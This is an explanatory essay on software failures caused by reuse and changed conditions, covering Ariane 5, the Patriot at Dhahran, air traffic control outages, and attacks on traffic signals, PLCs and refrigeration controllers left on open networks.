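1. The conversion produced an error, and the program had no instructions for dealing with an error at that point.
2. The unit's specification required it to respond to any such exception by reporting a failure, saving the details in memory and shutting down its processor.
3. The main computer could not switch to the backup unit, which had shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier.
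4. The active unit transmitted a diagnostic pattern of bits, and the main computer used the pattern as flight data.
5. These false data indicated a large deviation from course. The main computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go to correct it.
6. The rocket turned until it was more than 20 degrees off the direction of the airflow. The aerodynamic load tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

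There is little doubt about this sequence. Searchers recovered both units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and investigators read the details of the failure from the units' memory. When engineers ran the unit's software on the ground with the flight's actual trajectory, the same events followed.

The alignment program would have stopped by itself about ten seconds after the overflow. The number that overflowed was no longer of any use, and the error ended the flight only because it made the units shut down. A unit that stops in flight cannot easily recalculate its orientation. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board pointed out that the units could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's attitude.

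### Why the conversion had no protection

The programmers had looked for this kind of error. They examined every operation that might cause an exception and found seven variables whose conversion could overflow. They protected only four, because each protection used processing time and the project had set a target of 80% for the computer's maximum workload. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that these values either had a physical limit or had a large margin of safety. Colin O'Halloran, a member of the inquiry, remembered it slightly differently in Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020). He said the programmers originally had a guard against this overflow and removed it to reduce the computer's workload.

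In *Put it in the contract*, an article about the accident, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) defend the programmers. They argue that the analysis was right for Ariane 4's trajectory and that an engineer who has proved that something cannot happen is entitled not to check for it. The conclusion was certainly right for Ariane 4. As a crude estimate, if horizontal bias grew steadily and reached the limit after 30 seconds on Ariane 5, then at a fifth of the rate it would have reached about 27% of the limit in the 40 seconds that the program ran on Ariane 4. But "proved" is too strong, because the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables, and it found that the designers had not fully understood what values horizontal bias could take after lift-off.

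Nobody corrected the assumption for the new rocket, because the companies had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The inquiry's report gives no reason for this decision, which Leveson calls very strange. As a result, the supplier never tested the unit against the new flight path, though it tested rigorously against environmental factors, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to require. Engineers could have run a flight path test on the ground by turning the unit on a table while feeding it simulated accelerometer signals, and the overflow would have appeared.

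Simulations of the whole flight control system offered another chance to find the error. The project had planned to include real inertial units in them but decided in 1992 to use a software model instead. One reason was that the units should already be considered fully qualified. The other reasons concerned precision and timing, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted those as technically valid. However, the Board thought it risky to treat the unit as proven based on separate tests or earlier use on Ariane 4. Trust in the unit from its use on Ariane 4 thus helped to remove the test that would have exposed the error.

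### Why the backup failed too

Ariane 5 carried two inertial units with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over. This is a sensible defence against random faults such as a broken component. If each unit had a hypothetical one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down during a flight, and the breakdowns were independent, the chance of losing both would be one in a million.

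That calculation does not apply to an error in the software. Both units ran the same program and measured the same flight, so a velocity that stopped one would stop the other. The backup made matters slightly worse, because it was the reason for shutting down a unit at the first exception. That rule shut down both units, though neither had a hardware fault. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributed the rule to the Ariane programme's habit of considering only random hardware failures, which meant assuming that an exception came from a broken unit and that the other unit still worked.

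Leveson doubts that having separate teams write different programs for the two units would solve the problem. She cites an experiment she ran with John Knight, which showed that independently written versions do not fail independently, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same unusual or difficult inputs, even if the mistakes themselves differ. Extra versions also need more software to manage them. In a NASA study of an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control system, every software problem in flight testing came from the part that managed the redundancy.

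Her evidence shows that different versions give less protection than the simple multiplication suggests, not that they give none. A second program that stored horizontal bias in a larger format would have kept working during this flight. But both teams would have worked from a specification that omitted Ariane 5's trajectory, so neither would have had a reason to choose one.

### Patriot at Dhahran: an error that grew with time

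The Patriot is a mobile system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report to Congress by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), engineers designed it for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph, twice the speed of sound. They expected each battery to operate for only a few hours in one place, so that the enemy would not find it.

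In the Gulf War the US Army generally put Patriots in permanent positions to defend bases and cities against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that travel at about 3,750 mph. On 25 February 1991 a Scud struck an Army barracks near the air base at Dhahran. Alpha Battery, the Patriot battery protecting the base, had been running for more than 100 hours and did not engage the missile. The attack killed 28 people and wounded 98, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), an article based on Army documents.

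After the Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the object's velocity and the time of the detection to predict where it will be next. The system then processes only the radar signals from a limited region around that point, called the range gate. If an object appears there, the system treats it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system filters out the missile's echo.

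The computer kept time by counting tenths of a second since it was switched on. To obtain seconds, the program multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has an endless expansion, as one third does in decimal, and the computer's registers had room for only 24 bits. The computer scientist Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about 0.000000095. The clock therefore lost that fraction of a second at every tick. In 100 hours there are

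100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks,

and the accumulated error is

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 s ≈ 0.34 s.

GAO gives a timing error of 0.3433 seconds, which matches the unrounded calculation. A Scud travelling at 3,750 mph, or about 1,676 metres per second, covers about 576 metres in that time, but GAO published a shift of 687 metres. The table compares GAO's figures with speed multiplied by time.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) | Shift published by GAO (metres) |
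|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 46 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 115 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 276 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 414 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 576 | 687 |

In every row of the published table, dividing the distance by the clock error gives about 2,000 metres per second, so the gap comes from the speed. The table is evidently based on a Scud flying at that speed, about 4,470 mph, but the report's text gives 3,750 mph and does not explain the difference. Nothing important depends on which speed is right. According to GAO, the system loses a Scud when the gate has shifted by half its width, which happens after about 20 hours. At 100 hours the shift was five times as large as at 20.

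### A repair that introduced the failure

Skeel noticed that this arithmetic does not fully explain the failure. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since it was switched on. If both times come from the same slow clock, the errors almost cancel. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than two millimetres.

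According to Skeel, the timing errors had cancelled out until programmers adapted the software for ballistic missiles. They added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, but inserted it in only some of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate time for one pulse from an accurate time for another. After 100 hours, it would have calculated a one-second interval as 1.3433 seconds and placed the range gate more than half a kilometre too far along the Scud's path.

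The GAO report does not mention the missed insertions, and Skeel attributes the account only to "further inquiries". But it explains why a steady clock error affected tracking at all, which the official description does not. It also complicates the argument about misapplication, because the Patriot's programmers were adapting their system to a new use, as MYCIN's makers had done for meningitis, and adapting it partially was worse in this respect than not adapting it at all.

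### Two weeks of warning

The Army had evidence of the problem two weeks before the attack. US commanders had not attached data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Alabama office that maintained the software received their data, which showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running.

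The shift grows in proportion to time, so a shift of 20% in eight hours is 2.5% an hour and reaches the 50% limit after 20 hours. GAO found that Army officials never used the Israeli data to calculate this. They thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time.

Army officials corrected the Patriot software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a correction was on its way, but they did not specify how many hours. In the meantime, users could have avoided the problem by switching the computer off and on every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, but crews could not tell from the message when to do so.

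The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. GAO attributes the delay to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. The Seattle Times reports that the tape arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February but reached Alpha Battery only after the attack. Both dates could be right if the tape was on its way to the battery in between. Installing an update meant shutting a Patriot down for at least an hour or two, longer than a restart took.

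Even with a correct range gate, Alpha Battery might not have stopped the Scud that hit the barracks. Army investigators considered the software the most likely reason the battery failed to fire, but said the exact reason would never be known for certain. If the battery had fired, it could still have missed. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of Patriot engagements, although the data were limited and the true rate may have been higher.

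### The objection that these were ordinary bugs

Engineers disagree about what kind of mistake destroyed Ariane 5. The official finding was specification and design errors in the software. Jézéquel and Meyer considered design, implementation and testing before calling it a reuse error. Le Lann, in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, places the fault in the engineering of the whole rocket. In his view, somebody who understood Ariane 5 should have specified that alignment must stop at lift-off. New software would have needed the same requirement, so he rejects reuse as the explanation.

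Le Lann is right about the missing instruction, but he understates the role of reuse. A team writing software only for Ariane 5 would have had no reason to run alignment during the flight. The function was there because Ariane 4 had needed it. Le Lann himself makes much the same point when he calls the vehicle that flew "Ariane 4.5".

The case for an ordinary bug is stronger for the Patriot. *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) identifies two design faults. The program represented time badly, and it used the time since start-up when a shorter interval would have done. Correcting either fault would have prevented the failure. Ladkin also notes that the GAO report does not specify whether the system's requirements ever included a maximum running time. If they did not, the designers merely expected the system to run for no more than a few hours, and a crew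 that ran its battery for four days did not violate any requirement.

The same code did no harm on Ariane 4, the rocket it was written for. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board explained that Ariane 4's horizontal velocity could not become large enough in the first 40 seconds of flight to make the conversion overflow. The conversion was a weakness on both rockets, but it caused a failure only on Ariane 5's new trajectory.

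The Patriot's original software would apparently have been safe too because, by Skeel's account, its timing errors cancelled. Even the faulty revision would have done little harm under the conditions the designers expected. After four hours of running, the clock error is about 0.014 seconds, in which an aircraft at 1,500 mph flies nine metres. The shift for the Scud was 576 metres, about 62 times as large. The Scud was two and a half times as fast as the aircraft, but the battery had run 25 times as long, so the running time mattered far more than the target's speed.

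Both failures depended on use outside the software's design limits, although the Patriot's came closer to being a defect that would have appeared in normal use. The Army had already modified the Patriot's software for Scuds, so by February 1991 fast missiles were arguably within the conditions it was designed for, and only the long running time was outside them. *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe* (Leveson and Weiss, 2004) describes a similar case in medicine, in which the software error behind the deaths caused by the Therac-25 radiation machine had been harmless in an earlier model. In such cases, removing either the weakness in the code or the change of setting prevents the harm.

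Leveson's conclusion that safe use in one environment provides no information about safety in another seems too strong. Le Lann reports that the next two Ariane 5 flights, which he counts as successes, had alignment switched off after lift-off. He adds that experts who examined the rest of the software told him of only non-fatal errors. Much of what had worked on Ariane 4 evidently also worked on Ariane 5. Leveson's practical point still holds, because no one could tell from the Ariane 4 flights which part would fail.

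The two systems also differed in the warning they gave. Ariane's inertial units detected the error at once, but the main computer could not distinguish their failure report from flight data. The Patriot's computer did not detect its own error, which grew for days. Frequent checks of the range gate could have revealed this drift before it became dangerous, as the Israeli recordings did. Monitoring Ariane's inertial units in flight would not have helped, because the active unit failed only about 0.05 seconds after the backup.

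For Ariane, the check had to happen before launch, and it would have been small. The programmers had already identified seven variables that posed a risk and protected four of them, so someone only had to compare the other three with the new trajectory.

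## Air traffic control software given places and flights it did not expect

Ariane 5 was a new rocket running an old program, so the program's setting had clearly changed. Cases from air traffic control are harder to classify. A control centre's program may fail because it came from another country, because an unusual aircraft appears, or because an ordinary airliner's flight plan contains a detail that is hard to process.

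A failure is a defect, however rare the input, if the specification covered the case or should have, given the job the buyer wanted done. If the builders had good reason to leave the case out, anyone who later used the program for it misapplied the program. This test is more useful than limiting a system's design domain to the inputs that engineers had tried, because under that definition every untested input would be a misapplication and almost no failure would count as an ordinary bug.

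### American software and the Greenwich meridian

Britain's flight data system, the National Airspace System (NAS), descends from one that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used. According to a story software engineers tell about the transfer, the American program could not handle zero degrees longitude, which no American controller had needed, and it folded the map of Britain along the Greenwich meridian.

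Such a fault could arise if a programmer in the mainland United States, which lies entirely west of Greenwich, stored longitude as degrees west with no sign to mark east. Norwich is about 1.3° east, so a program that ignored the sign would place it 1.3° west, just west of Leicester. A degree of longitude is about 68 km at that latitude, so the error would be about 176 km.

There is little evidence that this happened. The story circulates mainly through Nancy Leveson's teaching and writing. Her lecture slides *Reuse* (1999) list "British ATC" beside Ariane 5 and the Therac-25 but give no date or description of the fault.

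Richard Worby, an engineer who worked on the transfer, remembered it more favourably. On the website Marconi Radar History, he recalls that he and two colleagues spent months specifying how to adapt the FAA equipment to British conditions, and says he heard that it largely did the job. His account of the result is hearsay too, but he knew first-hand that people had examined the American assumptions. They may have found and corrected a longitude fault before any controller used the program.

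The software's American origin is well documented. NATS, which runs air traffic control over Britain, confirms that it based NAS, the system still handling most UK airspace in 2023, on a similar FAA system. NATS explains on its website that programmers have since rewritten much of the software in such systems and engineers have replaced all the hardware. If the longitude story is true, it is the clearest misapplication in this section, because the American programmers had a sound reason to ignore the meridian, but it is better used as an illustration than as evidence.

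Greenwell and Knight, in *What Should Aviation Safety Incidents Teach Us?*, describe a better documented case of software that depended on its location, an FAA program that alerts controllers when an aircraft flies too low. The FAA ran it at nearly 200 sites, each with its own terrain data and settings. On Guam it gave so many false alarms that managers suppressed alerts within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The program covered a radius of 55 nautical miles, so this silenced it over about 96% of its area.

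In August 1997 a Korean Air 747 descended too early on its approach to Guam and hit a hill. Of the 254 people on board, 26 survived. Investigators mainly blamed the crew, but a simulation showed that the program would have alerted controllers 64 seconds before impact if local settings had not suppressed its warnings.

### Reused code at Swanwick

In the 1990s NATS commissioned a new centre at Swanwick in Hampshire to control traffic over southern Britain. Its contractor had been building a system for the American FAA, which cancelled it. *Development Problems with the new U.K. National En-Route Center (NERC)*, a page by Peter Ladkin's RVS research group at Bielefeld University, puts the reused American code at about one million lines out of two million, though Ladkin offers the figure only as his understanding. The project cost more than £350 million and was repeatedly delayed.

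Ladkin (1998) noted in evidence to a House of Commons subcommittee that the Swanwick software could run a few workstations at the same time but not all of them, and that the American system had shown the same symptom. This suggests that the defect came with the code. Both centres needed many workstations at once, so the move to Britain had not broken any assumption about the number in use.

Software from the same decade failed in December 2014. CAA's *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014* (2015) records that a computer supplying information to controllers stopped at 14:44. The Conversation's *Air traffic control failure shows we need a better approach to programming* describes a latent fault from the 1990s, connected with the limit on the number of active workstations. An identical backup failed in the same way. The fault's date suggests that it could have come from the reused American code,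 but does not prove it.

### The U-2 over Los Angeles

On 30 April 2014 the FAA's Los Angeles centre lost the use of ERAM, its system for processing flight plans and predicting whether aircraft will come too close together. The trigger was a flight plan for a U-2, an American spy plane that cruises at about 60,000 feet, far above airliners.

The FAA explained a few days later that the U-2 was flying under visual flight rules, which are more typical of light aircraft at low altitude. ERAM therefore processed the flight as if it were below 10,000 feet and began working out how to keep it clear of all the traffic there. This used so much memory that it interrupted the system's other work.

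Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the U-2's flight plan contained no altitude and took the plane in and out of the centre's airspace many times, which brought the plan close to the limit on data for a single flight. It said a controller entered 60,000 feet, but the software still checked every altitude from the ground up and then restarted repeatedly. The two accounts differ on the range of altitudes, but in both, uncertainty about one aircraft's height led to more calculation than the computer could manage.

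The FAA had the problem under control within about an hour, but the disruption had already spread. At Los Angeles International Airport, airlines cancelled about 50 flights and more than 400 others ran late. The FAA then required an altitude in every flight plan and added memory to the system.

The U-2 was unusual traffic for ERAM, but it was foreseeable. The US Air Force had based U-2s in California for decades, and the centre handled military flights as part of its work. ERAM's specification should have covered them, so the failure was closer to a defect than to a misapplication. But like MYCIN in McCarthy's cholera example, ERAM lacked a fact it needed. MYCIN had no variable for death, while ERAM had one for altitude but filled it with an assumption that suited a different kind of aircraft.

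### The British failure of August 2023

NAS entered service long before Europe adopted its present format for flight plans, so NATS needs another program, FPRSA-R, to convert incoming plans into a form that NAS can use. FPRSA-R stopped on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday and one of the busiest days of the year. The fullest account is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the Civil Aviation Authority appointed.

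At 08:32 FPRSA-R received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The plan complied with international rules. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had converted it to the European format and added waypoints, the named points that define a route. FPRSA-R had to extract the British part of the journey. It correctly found the point of entry, then searched for an exit. A waypoint qualified as the exit only if it also appeared in the airline's original plan.

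| Possible exit | In the airline's original plan? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SITET | No, Eurocontrol had added it | Rejected |
| ETRAT | No | Rejected |
| DVL (Deauville, France) | The letters appeared, but meant Devil's Lake, North Dakota | Accepted |

The flight was due to pass Devil's Lake before it left North America. FPRSA-R matched the letter code for Devil's Lake to the wrong place and produced a route whose exit point from British airspace came well before its entry point. The program registered this as a critical error and disconnected itself so that controllers would not receive corrupt data.

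The backup took over and received the same plan. It had its own power supply and was in a separate room, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so it stopped too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. Like Ariane 5's second inertial unit, the backup was mainly for hardware failures. Frequentis Comsoft, the supplier, agreed in hindsight that once a plan had stopped the first system, the design should have kept that plan from reaching the second.

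Restarting FPRSA-R did not help, because the message system that supplied it kept each plan in a queue until FPRSA-R confirmed receipt. FPRSA-R stopped before it could confirm this one, so every new connection delivered the same plan again.

The engineer with the authority to restart the hardware was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS contacted the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, only after more than four hours. The supplier's staff knew how the two systems interacted and, by their own estimate, found the solution within 30 minutes. NATS engineers then moved the flight plan into a separate queue, and automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

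### A defect, and a check that disappeared

The failure had little to do with using the software outside its intended setting. The program was running in the country it was meant for, and the aircraft was an airliner on a scheduled route. Duplicate codes are a familiar problem, as more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share an abbreviation. NATS had given the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, a design document that covered the relevant condition. The company told the CAA panel that the coding was more complex than expected and that its programmers missed the logic for that condition.

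NATS stresses that the failure was unlikely because it required six features in one flight plan, including duplicate waypoints on either side of British airspace and a real exit point missing from the airline's version. None of the more than 15 million plans that FPRSA-R had processed since 2018 had this combination. NATS is probably right that testers could not have tried every combination, but a test of the written requirement on duplicates could have exposed the missing code without anyone having to guess this one.

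The record of 15 million plans is also less reassuring than it seems, because it covers more than one version of the program. In June 2024 NATS tested the original 2018 software on the plan that had caused the failure. That version lacked the same piece of logic, but a separate check detected that the result was invalid. The software would have sent the plan to staff for manual handling and continued processing the others.

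Frequentis Comsoft substantially rewrote the program in 2021, when NATS introduced free route airspace in the upper airspace controlled from Prestwick in Scotland. Free route airspace lets airlines plan more direct routes. The new version left out the check, which NATS had never known about. As with the Patriot, an adaptation to new conditions made the software more vulnerable, so the change of setting played a small, indirect part in the failure. Leveson and Weiss recommend that engineers record the reasons for a design as well as how it works. A note explaining the check would have given the programmers a better chance of keeping it.

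### What stopping achieved and what it cost

The software stopped, which kept a false route from reaching controllers. NATS examined radar, flight data and safety reports from 08:32 until 17:00 and found no flight safety events caused by the failure. NAS held data for the next four hours of flights, but the data became less accurate as aircraft changed their routes and times. Staff entered updates by hand but could handle only about 60 plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a normal busy period.

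NATS then reduced traffic to a level this slower method could support. It accepted 360 flights an hour across UK airspace from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. It lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

American experience also suggests that this kind of stoppage mostly causes delay. Ladkin told the Commons subcommittee of 11 complete outages at US en-route centres in the year to September 1995. They lasted nearly 200 hours in total, and only one involved aircraft under control coming closer together than the rules allow.

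The CAA estimates that the 2023 failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 waited more than three hours, and at least another 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. There were no flight safety events, but some passengers suffered physically. Some could not reach medication they had packed in their suitcases, and one disabled woman had not fully recovered several months later.

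NATS defended the decision to stop everything on the grounds that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were affected, and that the error prevented it from finishing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue. The panel still thought the software should have been designed to set the faulty plan aside. The 2018 check strongly supports the panel's view, since the earlier software could have set this plan aside. Stopping may still be the safest response to an error that no check detects, although the CAA has said it will work with NATS to ensure that FPRSA-R can keep running after unforeseen errors too.

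NATS estimated that hiring about 200 more people, at £10.75 million a year, could provide 80% of the automatic system's capacity during the busiest seven months. This would pay for itself only if it prevented the entire cost of a failure this large once every seven to nine years. NATS also expected more typing errors. The panel agreed that hiring on this scale was not justified.

The CAA had not audited any of the changes to FPRSA-R, largely because it thought a failure was unlikely to endanger aircraft. It was right about that, but it did not normally consider lost capacity when choosing which systems to audit, and the panel recommended that it should. NATS now plans to replace both FPRSA-R and NAS in 2030, having earlier aimed for 2015. The panel expects the staff who know how to maintain the old systems to have retired by then.

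## Traffic signals and industrial controllers placed on open networks

FPRSA-R stopped because of how it processed a flight plan from a legitimate sender. The problem with controllers on open networks is that they correctly carry out ordinary commands from someone the owner never meant to have control.

Engineers who design a controller for a locked cabinet or a closed plant may program it to reject malformed commands or values outside the normal range, but they don't have it check who sent a command, because they rely on locked doors to keep unauthorized people out. The equivalent for networks is the trusted network assumption, the assumption that anything arriving over the network comes from someone authorized to send it.

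If the owner adds a radio link or a mobile modem, the lock no longer limits who can operate the equipment. This kind of controller does not identify who sent a command, so it processes a stranger's command the same way as a technician's.

Linking controllers together also spreads the damage from a single weak point. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city has 100 junctions, each with an independent 1% chance of a weakness that would let an intruder in. If the junctions are isolated, an intruder who tries them all can expect to control one. If they share a network on which every device trusts every other, one weak junction gives access to all 100. The chance that at least one is weak is

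1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

so the intruder can expect to control 63 junctions on average, although no junction has become any weaker.

### The Michigan signal network

*Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) was the first public security evaluation of a traffic signal system in service. A Michigan road agency, which asked to remain anonymous, let the University of Michigan researchers examine its network of just under 100 signals.

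Traffic signals began as standalone hardware that ran on fixed schedules. Cabling this agency's very large area would have cost too much, so it linked its junctions by radio to a central server. Staff could then monitor traffic and change a junction's timings without driving there. The researchers cite a Boston study which calculated that retiming 60 junctions in one district could save $1.2 million a year.

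The researchers found three main weaknesses:

1. The radio links had no encryption, which left the network open to outsiders.
2. The devices on the network still had their factory usernames and passwords.
3. The controllers ran old software with a known flaw.

The agency was only partly to blame. Owners could not change one of the controller's passwords, and the setup software for one type of radio stopped working if they changed the radio's password. The controller could limit what each user did, but the maker shipped it with this feature switched off. The maker had also fixed the software flaw in a later version but left the fix out of its update notes, and the researchers learned of it only by asking.

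With the agency's cooperation, the researchers took control of the lights at a working junction. Access to the controller let them change how long each light lasted, freeze the lights or turn them all red. They pointed out that an intruder could also give himself green lights along his route, or put the lights at neighbouring junctions out of sync across a whole city. Drivers would probably mistake the resulting congestion for poor traffic management.

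Ghena and colleagues examined only one agency's network and inferred that others were similar. The inference has some support, since another researcher had found comparable faults in a different company's road sensors. The controller's maker also replied that it had followed the industry standard and that "it is that standard which does not include security". But the findings are twelve years old, and they are better evidence of how the weakness arose than of the condition of American signals today.

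### What the conflict monitor still prevented

The researchers could not keep conflicting green lights on at the same time, even after taking full control of the controller, because each cabinet contained a malfunction management unit, or conflict monitor, between the controller and the lights. Engineers define the permitted combinations of lights by wiring them together on the monitor's circuit board. If the controller commands any other combination, or makes a yellow or red light too short, the monitor overrides it and switches the junction to a safe state such as flashing red. The junction stays in that state until someone resets it by hand.

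The monitor is an independent interlock, a separate device that blocks a dangerous state whatever the main controller commands. Engineers installed it to protect against faults, but it also worked against intruders because software could not alter the wiring. According to Ghena and colleagues, using the idea elsewhere requires a device that can reliably detect an unsafe command and force the equipment into a safe state. A road junction meets both conditions, since conflicting greens are always wrong and drivers can cope with flashing lights. A rocket in flight, such as Ariane 5, has no equivalent safe state.

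The monitor was also still working in the setting its designers had assumed. Strangers could reach the controller over the radio link, but to reach the monitor they still had to break into a roadside cabinet in view of passing drivers. The researchers assumed that their intruder could not do this, and noted that someone who did could remove the monitor's protection entirely.

The monitor also allows some harmful commands, such as red in every direction or very short green lights. An intruder could also trip the monitor on purpose. Because every reset requires a visit, he could disable signals faster than technicians could restore them. The result would mostly be delay, as in the British flight plan failure, but delaying an ambulance can endanger the person waiting for it.

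### Talking pedestrian crossings

In April 2025, pedestrians in the Californian cities of Palo Alto, Menlo Park and Redwood City heard imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg from the speakers at crossings, because somebody had replaced the audio files. In *Crosswalk signals were hacked because of a weak password*, Hernandez explains that Caltrans, the state transport department, had never changed the manufacturer's default passwords. She found this in emails that her newspaper requested under the state's public records law.

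Newer crossing units accept Bluetooth connections from a phone nearby. With the older type, a person has to open a central box to load new audio. An older crossing on one of the affected roads was not tampered with, but this is weak evidence about the effect of wireless access. The tampering affected only signals that Caltrans owned, so the passwords mattered too. Either a closed box or a new password alone might have prevented it.

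The messages were a prank, but blind pedestrians use the audio to know when they may cross. LFLegal (2025), a website on disability rights law, called the tampering dangerous and a civil rights violation. Caltrans responded by switching off the audio, which ended the prank but left blind pedestrians without it until Caltrans restored it.

Denver had a similar case in March 2026, months after the explanation for the California case became public. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Hijack Denver Crosswalk Signals* reports that somebody tampered with at least two new units on East Colfax Avenue. The city had recently switched them on and had not yet changed the factory passwords.

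### Attacks on PLCs in water and energy

In November 2023 CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, began attacking Unitronics programmable logic controllers in the United States. The attackers got into a controller at a pumping station run by the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, in Pennsylvania, and staff switched to manual operation. The campaign compromised at least 75 devices across several sectors, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the FBI and other US agencies. The attackers replaced the valid programs on the devices with malicious ones.

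The advisory is mainly about a newer campaign that has disrupted PLCs since at least March 2026. The version the agencies published on 7 April centred on controllers from Rockwell Automation, and their 22 July update added Schneider Electric, Siemens and possibly other makers. The victims include local governments, water and wastewater systems, and energy organisations.

The attackers reached the PLCs over the internet using the manufacturers' own programming software. The agencies attribute the access to internet exposure and poor configuration, and say they are not reporting a new vulnerability in the products. A PLC that accepts new programs from an engineer's laptop inside the plant may also accept them from a rented server abroad while working as designed.

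Once they had access, the attackers changed or deleted program logic and falsified the data on operators' screens. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without warning. At one site, the attackers kept the logic that ran the downstream equipment but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. The plant could have looked normal to its operators. The agencies report operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases.

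Michigan's conflict monitor would have been hard to defeat in this way because its safe combinations were set in the wiring. The limits at the American site were in the program that the attackers rewrote. A limit stored in a PLC protects against an operator's mistake or a faulty reading, but offers little protection against someone who can reprogram the PLC.

After the April warning, Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices, counted 5,219 exposed Rockwell controllers worldwide. About 3,900 of them were in the United States, according to Particle.news' *CISA Orders Immediate Protections as Iran-Linked Hackers Target Internet-Facing Industrial Controllers*. Many were on mobile phone networks, which owners use to reach equipment at remote sites. The count covers only one manufacturer, and the exposed controllers had not necessarily been compromised.

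Service companies sometimes make these connections instead of the owners. The agencies note that some of these companies depend on the internet to monitor and maintain equipment and may not be fully aware of the threat. A water authority's staff may therefore believe their plant is isolated from outside networks when a contractor has connected a modem to its pump controller.

### Refrigeration controllers

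On 11 October 2026 attackers changed the settings of fridges and freezers in French supermarkets. The attack affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, according to a Fortune report that UA.News' *Хакеры атаковали холодильные системы в восьми странах Европы* summarises in Russian. Some units reached 50°C, stores threw away fresh and frozen food, and a few reported fires. National Law Review's *CISA + Partners Warn Industrial Refrigeration Industry About Cyberattacks* gives estimated losses of tens of millions of euros.

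Refrigerators typically warm up slightly overnight to defrost, as IT-Online's *Cybersecurity hack caused supermarket fridges to heat up* (2026) explains. The attackers put them into defrost mode and let the temperature rise much further. Because the equipment needs to defrost, a controller cannot simply block that function. It would need a limit on how warm the cabinet may become, or some way to check who had changed the setting.

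The controllers came from Danfoss, a Danish company. Danfoss told IT-Online that the attack mainly affected two models it had phased out in 2016 and 2021, and newer units with outdated software. It has not confirmed how the attackers got in.

A second wave on 2 November hit at least 115 supermarkets in seven other countries, by Fortune's count. *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (Coker, 2026) puts the number of countries at nine or more and reports that this wave involved a different range of controllers, from Copeland. Changing suppliers would therefore not have been a reliable defence.

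That night, attackers also used a supplier's remote monitoring software to reach cold rooms at three sites of the French blood service. Alarms alerted staff, who corrected the temperatures in time, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Could Remotely Shut Down Supermarket Freezers*. The service lost no blood products.

On 5 November five US agencies warned owners about attacks on refrigeration and temperature monitoring systems worldwide. They said the healthcare, chemicals, food and agriculture, and transport sectors depend on these systems. Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems that protect food* (2026) lists the effects they described, including spoiled stock, damaged equipment, fire, and harm to people who consume unsafely stored food or medicine. Staff may also be unable to see current temperatures, and so would miss the kind of warning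 that saved the French blood supplies.

According to CBS News' *Federal agencies warn organizations about potential cyberattacks on industrial refrigerators*, the agencies did not specify whether attackers had hit any refrigeration systems in the United States. Army investigators are looking into refrigeration failures that occurred at six US military bases in August. The Defense Department is treating the failures as suspected hacking, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*, but has not publicly established a cause.

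On the day of the French attack, Censys also found 2,991 Danfoss refrigeration control panels exposed on the internet, 1,825 of them in France. Infosecurity Magazine's *France: Internet-Exposed Danfoss Controllers Drop 71% After Attack* reports that the French number had fallen to 537 three days later. Updated and outdated panels disappeared at about the same rate, so owners were evidently disconnecting their controllers instead of updating them. If so many owners could disconnect within three days, the connection can't have been essential to keeping food cold, though some may have lost remote alarms or maintenance.

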